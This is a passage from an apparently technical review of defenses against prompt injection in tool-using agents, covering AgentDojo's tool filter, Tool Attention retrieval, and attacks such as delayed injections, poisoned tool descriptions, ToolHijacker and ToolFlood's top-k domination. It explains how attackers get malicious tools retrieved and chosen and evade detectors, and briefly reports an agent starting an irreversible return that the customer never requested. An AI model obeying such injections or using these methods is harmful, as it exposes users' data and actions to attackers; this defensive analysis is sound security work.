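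AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended work, leaves the action open in 12 of its 60 tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) uses the tool filter as a baseline on AgentDyn and warns that the filter can lose utility when a legitimate task needs a tool that can't be predicted from the request. Results for a related defense, Progent, show how large the loss might be. Progent limits the agent's calls to a policy that a model derives from the user's request. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced benign utility by at most 7 points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, however, benign utility with Progent was below 7% for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defense. These results are only a loose guide to the filter's performance, because Progent can update its policy during a task, which should make it more forgiving than the filter, but it also restricts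 arguments, which the filter doesn't.

Open-ended requests are also the easiest for attackers to exploit. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, 63.9% where only a detail was missing, and 43.3% where the request specified everything. When a user tells the agent to do whatever a web page says, an injected task on that page looks like a real one. A filter that allowed only tools that read data would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the work the user wanted.

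### An injection that waits

Debenedetti and colleagues describe another attack that their benchmark doesn't cover. AgentDojo starts a new conversation for each task, but real users often give an agent several tasks in the same conversation. An attacker can then inject an instruction to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

In the email example, the attacker might use the malicious message to instruct the agent to act normally until it can send email, then forward the user's mail. The agent has only `read_email` at first, so it writes a normal summary. The user then asks it to reply to a colleague, and the filter runs again and correctly includes `send_email`. The malicious instruction is still in the conversation, and the agent can now follow it.

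Choosing tools again for each task doesn't stop this, because the instruction and the tool still end up in the same context. Clearing the conversation between tasks would stop it, but the agent would then no longer understand a request like "send her that summary."

A long conversation also breaks the filter's requirement that the model choose tools before reading untrusted data. If the model sees the whole conversation when it chooses tools for the second task, it reads any injection from the first task before choosing. To prevent this, the software would have to show the model only what the user wrote. An injection could still get through, because users paste in text from other people.

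### Results on other models

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, ran the filter on an agent that used GPT-4.1 and got a very different result. Attack success fell to 0.79%, but utility under attack also fell, from 64.27% without a defense to 18.80%. ToolFence reran the filter on Qwen3-max and Llama 3.3 70B. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules for blocking tool calls, reran it on Gemma 4 26B in the banking environment only.

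| Agent's model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, filter | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.7% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 0.8% | 64.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 1.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 2.1% | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B (banking) | 46.5% | 11.8% | 64.9% | 49.7% |

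The rows aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ. The GPT-4o and Gemma figures come from the important-message attack alone. Shi and colleagues used four attacks and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, which makes their 0.79% more impressive. ToolFence averaged the results of six attacks. Within each row, however, both conditions were tested against the same attacks, and the filter always cut attack success by at least three quarters. It raised utility under attack only for GPT-4o.

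Benign utility also fell in the newer tests, from 66.3% to 48.3% on Qwen3-max, from 59.8% to 42.3% on Llama 3.3 70B, and from 79.2% to 58.3% on Gemma 4 26B. The Gemma figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. NOMOS attributes the loss to the filter's design: it decides once per task, not once per call, so it removes tools that the task turns out to need.

The banking environment is also where the filter let the most attacks through. Seven of its nine attack goals depend on who receives a payment, and many of its user tasks also involve payments, so the overlap between the tools needed for attacks and for user tasks is probably larger than 17% there.

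Even GPT-4o does worse with the filter in a later test. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports a benign utility of 68.0% with the filter and 81.4% without it. The filtered figure is close to the 69.7% that Shavit found in the 2024 logs, but the undefended agent did much better than it had in 2024. The filter may limit utility because even a more capable agent can't do a task if a tool it needs is missing. Under the important-message attack, however, utility was 62.1% with the filter and 46.7% without it. A user would therefore get more done with the filter only if they often met injections.

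### Why GPT-4.1 did so badly

Shi and colleagues suggest that the filter removed tools the user tasks needed, but they didn't test this. The 17% overlap supports their explanation. If the filter had kept exactly the tools each task needed, attacks should have succeeded in roughly 0.17 × 54.5% ≈ 9% of cases, but they succeeded in only 0.79% (5 of 629). In nearly all of the overlapping cases, the tools the attacker could have used are the ones the user's task requires, so if an attack failed because a tool was missing, the user's task was missing that tool too.

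*Les Dissonances* gives an example in which the user asked for stock prices and the filter removed the web search tool. The model probably didn't classify a search engine as necessary for looking up a price. AgentDojo prompts the model for the "necessary" tools, and a model that interprets the word literally will return a very short list.

The fault may also lie partly in how the filter's code handles the conversation. In the original version, the model's reply to the filtering instruction, a list of tool names, stays in the conversation when the agent starts work. The agent may then stop as if the job were finished, completing neither the user's task nor the attacker's. In ToolFence's tests, the agent started in a fresh conversation after filtering, and the loss of utility was much smaller, though the models were different too. Running GPT-4.1 both ways would show how much of the damage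 came from the tool list itself. Until someone does that, 18.80% is weak evidence about choosing tools in advance. The losses of roughly 13 to 21 points of benign utility in the other newer tests are a better guide to its effect on utility.

### Leaving reading tools in place

Shavit's experiments suggest that always allowing tools that only read the user's own data can recover some of the lost utility. His system also has a model plan the task from the user's request and the tool catalog before the agent reads anything else. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. He sorted AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools by hand: 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write or act on the outside world, and one fetches web pages. He let the agent call any of the 44, whether or not they were in the plan.

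Attack success at the harmful step didn't change. An injected instruction to read the user's files does no harm unless the agent then sends or changes something, and calls that do so still had to match the plan. The tool for fetching web pages can't be exempt, because an attacker can leak data through the address it requests. With this exemption and some checks on arguments, the system blocked calls in 8.8% of benign tasks, and attack success was 4.3%.

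Shavit replayed logs of old runs instead of rerunning the agent, and assumed that an agent whose call is blocked won't find another way to do the harm. Applying the exemption to the filter would also leave the descriptions of all 44 reading tools in the agent's context, including any that are poisoned.

### Attacks designed to get past the filter

All the AgentDojo results so far come from attacks not adapted to the filter. Testing only such attacks can make a defense look far better than it is. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has a language model rewrite an injection up to six times, using only each version's success rate as feedback. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks.

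AutoDojo tests ten defenses, but not the tool filter. Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, but only against PromptArmor and an undefended agent. The defenses in AutoDojo most similar to the filter are Progent and DRIFT, which both restrict the agent's calls to what a model derives from the user's request. They resisted attacks much better than PIGuard did. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT and reached 7.7% against Progent.

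The filter should hold up similarly, because rewording an injection doesn't change which tools the agent has. An attacker who knows about the filter has to work through the permitted tools, wait for a later task, or get a description into the catalog. If the model selects exactly the tools the task needs and the software enforces the list, even an injection the model always follows can succeed in at most the overlapping 17% of AgentDojo's cases. That limit is more than twice the 7.5% from 2024, and every unnecessary tool on the list raises it.

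Two experiments come closer to a direct test. *VeriGrey* (2026) uses feedback from an agent's behavior to search for injections that work. With the filter added to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, many attacks failed, but VeriGrey's injections still got the agent to complete five of the attacker's tasks, compared with three for a simpler method. The agent produced a patch every time, with or without the filter, but a patch may not fix the bug. Coding agents may be hard to protect with the filter because most of their jobs involve running commands, and a single command can do almost anything.

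ToolFence also includes tests on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread an injection over several records that the agent reads during a long task. A team of models refines each attack in advance. The filter lowered attack success from 76.3% to 40.4% on Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 45.4% on Llama 3.3 70B. Despite these large reductions, attacks still succeeded far more often than in any of the AgentDojo results.

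AgentDojo's standard attack is also becoming less useful as a test. Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and in Shavit's small live trial of a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defense. A filter can't improve on that, so any benefit to newer agents will show up only under stronger attacks.

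## Choosing tools by similarity to the request: Tool Attention

AgentDojo's tool filter has a language model read every tool description to make its list. Comparing the request with each description numerically and keeping the closest matches takes less computation. Anuj Sadani and Deepak Kumar, of the company Infrrd, built on this method in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, published in April 2026. They report that their system, Tool Attention, cuts the tokens used for tools by 95%, though this figure seems to leave out part of the prompt. They also project, without running a model, that it would lower the success rate of tool poisoning from 38% to 6%.

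### Retrieval with embeddings

The comparison relies on an encoder, a small neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Tool Attention's default encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for any text. Encoders learn from examples which texts should have similar embeddings. *MagicSelector* (2026), which proposes another tool retriever, uses a typical training method. The encoder receives a request, a tool that fits it and several tools that don't, and training moves the request's embedding closer to that of the matching tool and further from those of the others. As a result, "show my unpaid bills" and "list outstanding invoices" can have similar embeddings even though they have no words in common.

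The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, with two numbers per list instead of 384, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means they are at right angles and count as unrelated.

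Top-k retrieval applies this to a tool catalog. The software encodes every tool description once, in advance. When a request arrives, it encodes the request, computes its cosine with each tool description and keeps the *k* tools with the highest scores. According to Sadani and Kumar, encoding a typical request takes 30 to 60 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and searching up to 10,000 tools takes less than one millisecond.

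An encoder can't follow instructions, which gives it a security advantage over the language model in AgentDojo's filter. A description that orders the reader to choose a certain tool only changes that tool's embedding, and therefore its score. Attackers can still raise the score by writing descriptions that resemble likely requests, as in *ToolFlood* (2026).

### How Tool Attention works

Tool Attention needs a short summary of each tool, made up of its name and a shortened description, with a target of 60 tokens or fewer. The software encodes these summaries in advance. On each turn, it then does the following:

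1. It encodes the user's latest message, optionally with a running summary of the conversation.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the message and every tool summary.
3. It drops tools that score below a threshold (0.28 in the main test).
4. It drops tools whose preconditions the agent's current state doesn't meet.
5. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring tools that remain (10 in the main test).
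6. It puts the full schemas of those tools in the prompt, along with the short summaries of all the tools in the catalog.
7. If the model calls any other tool, the software refuses and returns an error that lists the available tools.

Sadani and Kumar call step 6 two-phase loading. The model learns which tools exist from the summaries and how to call the chosen ones from the full schemas. Step 7 makes the callable set the same as the visible set.

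The preconditions are small checks in code. One might require permission to write to GitHub, and another that a search has already returned a result. Sadani and Kumar argue that clever wording can't get around a check that reads the agent's actual state. This is true of a login, but less so of a check on the agent's earlier calls, since an injection could get the agent to run the search first.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email from a colleague, and the agent has five tools. With invented scores, a threshold of 0.28 and *k* set to 2, the selection could go like this:

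| Tool | Score | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | 0.61 | User is logged in: met | Schema loaded |
| `send_email` | 0.44 | User has approved a draft: not met | Left out by the precondition |
| `search_email` | 0.40 | User is logged in: met | Schema loaded |
| `delete_email` | 0.33 | User is logged in: met | Left out because two tools rank higher |
| `convert_currency` | 0.04 | None | Left out by the threshold |

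If the email contains an injected instruction to forward the user's messages, the model may call `send_email`, but the software will refuse.

The similarity score contributed little to this good result. It removed the currency converter, which was harmless, and ranked `send_email` second because sending email is close in subject to reading it. Cosine similarity measures how closely a tool's subject matches the request, not whether the task needs the tool or how much damage it can do. Only the precondition kept `send_email` out. With *k* at 10, `delete_email` would have been loaded too, since all five tools in the catalog fit within that limit.

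### Measured tokens and projected success

Sadani and Kumar tested the system on a simulated catalog of 120 tools from six servers, with 500 synthetic tasks. They assembled the prompt each method would send to a model and counted its tokens, but didn't run the tasks on a model. To estimate task success, they measured how well each method retrieved the tools a task needed, then converted the result using published figures from deployed agents and studies of long prompts.

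| Method | Tool tokens per turn (measured) | Task success (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 schemas | 47,312 | 72% |
| 30 tools chosen by hand | 11,865 | 58% |
| 10 most similar tools | 4,082 | 81% |
| Model looks tools up through a command line | 480 | 88% |
| Tool Attention | 2,368 | 94% |

The 22-point gain over loading everything is therefore an estimate, and Sadani and Kumar say so. They are less clear about step 7. They report that the software refused a call on 2.3% of turns and that the model chose an available tool on the next turn in 78% of those cases, but the benchmark had no model to make or correct calls.

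The token count has a different problem, which is that it seems to cover only the full tool schemas and not the summaries. Cutting 47,312 tokens to 2,368 gives the advertised saving of 95%, but the same paper puts the summaries of all 120 tools at 4,820 tokens, so a prompt that contains them can't be only 2,368 tokens long. Sadani and Kumar say they counted both parts, and their published code adds the two. But one of their comparisons supports the lower count being schemas only, because it lists zero tool tokens for a version of the system that loads only summaries.

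Including the summaries brings the total to 2,368 + 4,820 = 7,188 tokens. This is still a large saving, about 85%, but simply loading the ten most similar tools takes only 4,082 tokens. Because the summaries rarely change, caching can reduce the computation needed to resend them, but they still take up space in the context.

### The projected drop in tool poisoning

The security argument draws on *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which detects tool poisoning by measuring attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input as it writes a call. Sadani and Kumar use cosine similarity as a low-compute substitute for attention. They reason that a tool with a low score would have received little attention, so leaving it out won't change what the agent does. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Sadani and Kumar never measure attention.

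Similarity also fails as a stand-in for attention in the case that matters for security. The main finding of *MindGuard* is that a successful attack draws strong attention to a tool the agent doesn't call. A poisoned tool for adding numbers can have a low similarity to a request about email and still receive a lot of attention. Leaving that tool out helps because it changes what the agent does.

Sadani and Kumar estimated how much Tool Attention helps by adapting 50 poisoned tool descriptions from the MindGuard work and checking which ones it would load for the accompanying requests. It left out 46. From this they projected that attacks would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 38% when every schema is loaded.

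Six percent of 50 attacks is three. Only four of the poisoned descriptions got through, so the projection assumes that three of those four succeed, a 75% success rate. That is about twice the 38% assumed for the full catalog. Applying 38% to the four descriptions would have given 1.5 successes, or 3% of the 50. The higher rate may be reasonable, because a description close to the user's request could be more persuasive, but Sadani and Kumar don't explain it.

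The 38% figure would also vary with the model. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, poisoned descriptions hijacked about 8% to 77% of valid calls.

Excluding 46 of the 50 poisoned descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because choosing tools at random would exclude about as many. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing any tool retriever with random selection of the same number of tools. A random choice of 10 tools from 120 leaves out any given tool with probability 110/120, or about 92%, so it would leave out about 46 of 50 poisoned tools tested one at a time. Tool Attention's lists were probably even shorter, since 2,368 tokens fits only about six schemas of average length, and a random choice of six would leave out 47 or 48.

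A random list of tools would be useless for the user's task, so Tool Attention is still much better overall. But the simulation provides no evidence that similarity is particularly good at rejecting poisoned descriptions. The protection seems to come from loading few tools, and an attacker who writes a tool description to match the request could get the tool loaded much more often than chance would.

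### Poison in the summaries

Sadani and Kumar write that a poisoned tool description "never touches the model's attention layers" if it doesn't match the request. This is true of the full schema, but the tool's summary stays in every prompt. The model still reads some text about all 120 tools, and the servers' developers may have written that text.

Sixty tokens is roughly 45 words, enough for a false rule about where email must go, like the one Invariant Labs used against Cursor. The refusal in step 7 wouldn't stop that attack, because the agent would be calling a permitted tool.

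Shortening a description may remove the malicious part, but isn't guaranteed to. Sadani and Kumar provide a program that uses a language model to rewrite the summaries from the servers' own descriptions. They report that it makes summaries 63% shorter and improves retrieval, but they didn't design it as a security measure. The model reads the poisoned text, so it may copy the false rule as if it were important documentation, or follow a hidden instruction. A summary written by someone who has checked what the tool does would be safer, provided the software kept using it when the server changed its description.

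An attacker can also write an accurate, useful summary and hide malicious instructions in a parameter description. Tool Attention computes its score from the summary alone, so the software loads the poisoned schema when a user needs the tool.

The simplest fix is to leave the summaries out of the prompt and load only the chosen schemas. The encoder can still use the summaries when they aren't in the prompt. This would remove all text from the unselected tools and save 4,820 tokens per turn. However, the prompt would no longer describe the rest of the catalog, so the model couldn't alert the user to a suitable unselected tool or request it.

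Sadani and Kumar acknowledge that attackers could write tool descriptions to match requests, and recommend adding MindGuard's attention monitor. That monitor needs the model's internal attention weights, which are available to a company that runs an open model but not to a customer who calls a closed model over the internet.

### Choosing k and the threshold

To set the threshold, Sadani and Kumar use 100 to 200 example requests for which the right tool is known. They try values from 0.10 to 0.50 and keep the one with the best F1 score, a measure that balances missing tools against unnecessary ones. The best value is usually between 0.22 and 0.32. F1 is a questionable target for security because it treats all unnecessary tools alike, whether they convert currency or make payments.

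They recommend setting *k* fairly high, at 8 to 12, and relying on the threshold to remove irrelevant tools. Their projections show little benefit beyond that:

| Setting | Tokens for full schemas (measured) | Task success (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 5 | 1,320 | 91.4% |
| *k* = 10, threshold 0.28 | 2,368 | 94.2% |
| *k* = 20 | 4,190 | 94.4% |
| Threshold 0.15 | 3,270 | 93.9% |
| Threshold 0.40 | 1,480 | 88.2% |

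Raising *k* from 10 to 20 tools adds only 0.2 points of projected success. If the software loads all *k* tools and each has a 1% chance of being poisoned, as assumed earlier, the chance of loading at least one poisoned schema rises from about 10% to 18%.

Tests with real models suggest that short lists can reduce accuracy much more than these projections imply. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) ranked tools by cosine similarity to the conversation so far and checked whether GPT-5.4 picked the correct next tool. They supplied the correct earlier calls at every step, so one mistake couldn't cause another.

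| Catalog | 5 tools shown | 10 tools shown | All tools shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and telecom support (128 tools) | 27.7% | 34.4% | about 57% |
| Files, vehicles, trading and travel (128 tools) | 56.4% | 59.0% | about 61% |
| Banking (103 tools) | 9.5% | 12.5% | about 55% |

Choosing tools by similarity worked almost as well as showing all of them when the catalog covered unrelated subjects. It did badly on the retail and telecom catalog, which Kher and colleagues had filled with tools that are easy to confuse. Accuracy there reached only 50%, even with 30 tools shown. In banking, most calls went to general tools, such as one for searching the bank's documents, whose descriptions don't resemble any particular request. These figures measure accuracy on single steps rather than completed tasks, and the setup lacks Tool Attention's preconditions and summaries. Even so, the measured results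 make a projected success rate of 94% hard to accept for catalogs like these.

The result can reverse in a larger catalog. Gillespie and Perry tested 584 enterprise tools in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026). Accuracy was 42.1% with every tool shown and 52.5% with only the 20 closest to the request by embedding. Choosing 20 tools by shared words gave only 32.8%, because many enterprise tools are described in the same words.

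Repantis and colleagues separated the two effects of a short list: the right tool is more likely to be missing, but the model is more likely to pick it if it's there. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests from a catalog of 370 functions, ranked by word matching:

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it when listed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
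| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The varying list came from a small program trained to stop adding tools when another one was unlikely to be worth including. On average, it did nearly as well as the fixed list of five with fewer than half as many tools, and that small loss is worth accepting if each extra schema may be poisoned. The loss was larger on harder requests. When the right tool ranked second to fifth, the model chose it 60.9% of the time with the fixed list and about 48% with the varying list. The varying list included the right tool in 62.3% of these cases, and the model picked it in 76.8% of the cases where it was listed.

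No value of *k* suits every catalog. Using Tool Attention's encoder, Repantis and colleagues found the right function among the top five for 97.5% of requests in the 370-function catalog. On ToolBench, a benchmark with less tidy descriptions, the figure was 64.7%, even though the encoder had only 50 candidates to rank. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same encoder placed every needed tool in the top ten for only about 16% of requests in a catalog of 43,000 tools.

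Improving the encoder may help more than lengthening the list. Sadani and Kumar project a gain of 0.4 points from a larger encoder, but training an encoder on a company's own requests can help much more. In *VIVID* (2026), which describes an enterprise agent, training on 1,601 examples raised the share of requests with the right tool in the top five from 73% to 90%, and task success rose from 46% to 56%.

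### Tools that become relevant later

A higher *k* or a better encoder doesn't help much when the request gives no hint of a tool the agent will need, as with the to-do list in AgentDojo. Sadani and Kumar attribute 5 of the 29 failures in their simulation to tools that became relevant only after an intermediate result. They suggest encoding the request again after each result, which raised success by 1.7 points in preliminary experiments on multi-step tasks.

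In *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change on skills (written procedures for an agent) rather than tools. Retrieving skills at each step, instead of from the initial instruction, raised the share of steps with a suitable skill in the top three from 11.5% to 38.5%. Task completion improved by 2.9 and 5.6 points on the two easier levels of their benchmark but fell by 2.1 points on the hardest, partly because the agent repeated work. Searching with the full history worked less well than searching with the current context.

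Kher and colleagues instead use the order of calls. Their system records which tools followed which in past successful runs, then ranks the next tools by those records and by how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones. With five tools shown, GPT-5.4 picked the correct tool 61.9% of the time on the retail and telecom catalog, better than with all 128. In one case, a customer asked only for a return label. With every tool available, the model started the return, which can't be undone. When their system left that tool out, the model fetched the label. The system needs a log of successful runs and falls back on plain similarity whenever the agent does something new. It fell back on more than a third of steps when GPT-5.4 worked from its own earlier calls.

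Updating the list during a task also removes the main protection of AgentDojo's filter, which is that it chooses tools before the agent reads any outside data. An injected email can't affect the scores if Tool Attention encodes only the user's message, but if it also encodes the email, the attacker's text becomes part of the search query. In the five-tool example, an email full of text about forwarding messages could move `send_email`, which scored 0.44, to the top of the ranking. Its precondition would still keep it from being loaded until the user approved a draft, but a high-risk tool without one would be loaded.

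## Attacks on the tool retriever: ToolHijacker and ToolFlood

An attacker who can't get text into the search query can still attack through the tool descriptions. A selector ranks tools by how well their descriptions fit the request, and whoever publishes a tool writes its description. Even a copied description gets the same retrieval score as the original, as *ProbeID* (2026) points out in proposing a way to verify tools by their behavior. ToolHijacker uses its malicious tool's description to get that tool onto the short list and make the model choose it. ToolFlood fills the whole list with the attacker's tools.

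### Descriptions written to win

A tool's description can skew an agent's choice without containing any harmful instruction. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a tool provider who only wants more business than its competitors. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, and gave the agent five suitable tools for each, so each tool would receive about 20% of requests by chance. A language model then revised one tool's name and description over ten rounds, using the tool's share of requests as feedback. The average share rose to 81.6% on DeepSeek's chat model and 73.6% on gpt-oss-20B. Llama 3.1 8B was the most resistant of the six models, at 34.0%. These figures use each tool's best round, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Adding a fixed passage of praise to the end of the description worked better than the automated revisions on five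 of the six models.

When a marketplace pays providers by usage, honest companies also have a reason to slant their tool descriptions, so a selector may encounter many slanted descriptions even when nobody intends harm. Sneh and colleagues compare the effect to search engine optimization.

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) applied the same idea to malicious tools in *Spoofing the Toolbox*. Their attacker publishes a tool that imitates a legitimate one but also does something harmful, which the agent can't notice because it sees only the tool's reply. When shown ten tools, GPT-5 chose the malicious one in 92.1% of cases on one benchmark and 90.1% on another, although the attack had been tuned on a different model. People found the malicious descriptions about as suspicious as genuine ones, with average ratings of 4.00 and 4.03 on a scale from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least). A company whose staff approve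 tools by reading their descriptions would probably miss these.

### ToolHijacker

In both of those experiments, the model was always given the attacker's tool. If an agent uses a retriever, the search has to return that tool before the model can choose it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed ToolHijacker to get a single published tool both retrieved and chosen. They presented their paper, *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

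The attacker in ToolHijacker knows only what kind of task they want to capture, such as product searches, and the format in which the platform expects tool descriptions. They don't know the users' actual requests, the other tools in the catalog, the retriever, the value of *k* or the model, and they can't send test queries to the agent. They build a stand-in for the whole pipeline from models they have, and tune the malicious tool's description against it. The attack works only if the tuned description also works on the real system.

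The description has one part written for the retriever and another written for the model. In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the tool with the full description reached the retriever's top five every time, and the model chose it 99% of the time. With only the retriever part, the tool still reached the top five every time, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. With only the model part, it reached the top five 65% of the time, and the model chose it 63% of the time. A retriever therefore gives some protection against attackers who write only for the model.

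Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on two benchmarks, MetaTool, which has 199 legitimate tools, and a version of ToolBench with 9,650. One variant of the attack has a language model improve the description by trial and error. The other uses the internal gradients of open models, which indicate how each change of wording would affect the result. The success rates on GPT-4o were:

| Attack | MetaTool | ToolBench |
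|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to choose the tool | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, an attack on document search adapted to tools | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| ToolHijacker, trial and error | 96.7% | 88.2% |
| ToolHijacker, gradients | 92.2% | 83.9% |

All eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier. In an earlier version of the paper, the lowest attack success rate was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku. Dai and colleagues later ran ToolHijacker on GPT-5, without a retrieval step, and it succeeded in 80.9% and 88.7% of cases on their two benchmarks. Newer models are much better at ignoring planted commands, but that may not help much here, because the model is supposed to choose tools by their descriptions and a flattering description contains little for it to refuse.

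The defenses tested against ToolHijacker did badly. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its input, but the trial-and-error attack succeeded against it 99.6% of the time. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, did slightly better, but the earlier version of the paper reports attack success rates of 87% to 97%. Shi and colleagues also tried to detect the malicious descriptions. One detector, which checks whether a text stops a model from carrying out a simple test instruction, caught none of them. Another, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed 90% of the descriptions written with gradients, which should be easier to spot because they read less naturally.

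Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of obvious instructions in ToolHijacker's descriptions, but Dai and colleagues found strong imperative phrases in them. A language model asked to look for malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's. It flagged none from Dai and colleagues' own attack, so a good detector might stop ToolHijacker in its published form but not a more carefully written successor.

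### Top-k domination

In ToolHijacker, the attacker's tool has to compete with any legitimate tools on the list. *ToolFlood*, by Hussein Jawad and Nicolas Brunel, instead aims for top-k domination, in which the attacker's tools fill all *k* places and the model sees no legitimate tools.

The condition for this is easiest to state with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so that a smaller number means a closer match. Domination occurs when the attacker's *k*-th closest tool is closer to the request than the closest legitimate tool. Suppose *k* is 3 and a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow. With invented distances, the ranking might be:

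| Tool | Distance from the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first tool | 0.25 | Shown |
| Attacker's second tool | 0.31 | Shown |
| Attacker's third tool | 0.38 | Shown |
| `weather_forecast` (legitimate) | 0.42 | Hidden |
| `rain_radar` (legitimate) | 0.47 | Hidden |

The third malicious tool, at a distance of 0.38, keeps `weather_forecast`, at 0.42, out of the top three. If the malicious tool's distance were 0.45, `weather_forecast` would take third place and the model could still choose correctly, though the attacker would hold the other two places.

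The attacker needs only a few tools because similar requests have similar embeddings. If each weather request is a dot on a map, each malicious tool is the center of a circle that covers the dots near it. With *k* at 3, the attacker wants every dot inside at least three circles. A tool in the middle of the cluster covers many requests, including ones that nobody has made yet.

Small circles keep the malicious tools closer to the requests than any legitimate tool, but covering every dot takes more of them. In one test, Jawad and Brunel used 282 tools with a radius of 0.20 and filled the list for 94% of requests. With a radius of 0.60, they needed 16 tools but filled the list for only 14% of requests.

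### What 1% of a catalog buys

Jawad and Brunel ran the main test on 11,759 ToolBench tools with *k* at 5. For each of ten tasks, they prepared the attack with 100 requests and tested it on 50 others. The attack used 145 malicious tools on average, about 1.2% of the number of legitimate ones. These filled all five places for 91% of requests, and the three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) chose a malicious tool in 94.6% to 96.1% of cases. When they instead added 200 tools that weren't aimed at any particular requests, the success rate was 1% or less.

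The 1.2% seems to cover an attack on only one kind of request. The tool count is an average over attacks on single tasks, so capturing all ten tasks would take roughly 1,450 malicious tools, or 12% of the catalog. But a bigger catalog doesn't seem to require more malicious tools. The attack used 171 of them on MetaTool, which has only 199 legitimate tools.

An attack can also succeed without full domination. With five malicious tools, the model chose one of them for 64% of requests, and with 25 it did so for 93%. The reliability of these results with fewer tools is harder to judge because the paper's tables disagree. For 30 malicious tools on ToolBench, one table gives 93% success and 84% domination, but the breakdown by task averages 79% and 41%. In that breakdown, success ranged from 62% for route planning to 100% for text messaging.

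The choice of retriever made little difference. Jawad and Brunel prepared 30 malicious tools with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that Tool Attention uses by default, and tested them on three larger encoders. The success rate was 96% on Cohere's encoder, 95% on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 92% on an encoder trained to find tools. Preparing the attack with the OpenAI encoder gave slightly worse results, so the attacker doesn't need to know or match the target's retriever.

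These results measure only which tool the model chose. The malicious tools didn't do anything, so the harm in the experiment was that the user's task failed. A real attacker could have the tools steal data.

### A short list is easier to fill

Jawad and Brunel also varied the length of the list and the length the attacker prepared for. The table gives the share of requests for which malicious tools filled the list and the share for which the model chose one of them:

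| Malicious tools | List filled, 5 shown | List filled, 10 shown | Malicious tool chosen, 5 shown | Malicious tool chosen, 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, prepared for a list of 1 | 18% | 0% | 70% | 62% |
| 59, prepared for a list of 2 | 50% | 12% | 82% | 66% |
| 145, prepared for a list of 5 | 82% | 52% | 92% | 80% |
| 311, prepared for a list of 10 | 90% | 82% | 93% | 90% |

An attacker needed 145 malicious tools to fill 82% of lists when the agent showed five tools, and 311 when it showed ten. Halving the list therefore roughly halved the number of malicious tools needed to take it over, which counts against narrowing. If the selector picked five tools at random from the same catalog, about 6% of lists would include a malicious one, and almost none would consist entirely of malicious tools. With similarity search, an attacker who controlled about 1% of the catalog filled the whole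 list for nine requests in ten.

A better model can't solve this either, because the list contains no correct tool. GPT-4o declined to call any tool for 7.0% of requests under attack, compared with 2.0% normally. Declining avoids the malicious tool but leaves the task undone. Enforcing the list is otherwise good practice, but here it makes the problem worse, because an agent that is blocked from calling unlisted tools can't fall back on a legitimate tool it used earlier.

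For an attacker with a single tool, the effect of list length is more mixed. ToolHijacker's trial-and-error version succeeded 89% of the time when the list had one place and 99% when it had more than three, because the attacker's tool had to be the best match to get the only place. But when the attacker had prepared for a list of two, success fell as the real list grew from one tool to five, by 16 percentage points for the trial-and-error version and 50 for the other version. Longer lists included more legitimate tools that could do the job. Dai and colleagues, whose agents had no retriever, found that showing 20 tools instead of 10 lowered their attack's success from about 88% to 80%. Part of that drop may be because models make more mistakes of every kind when they have more tools to choose from.

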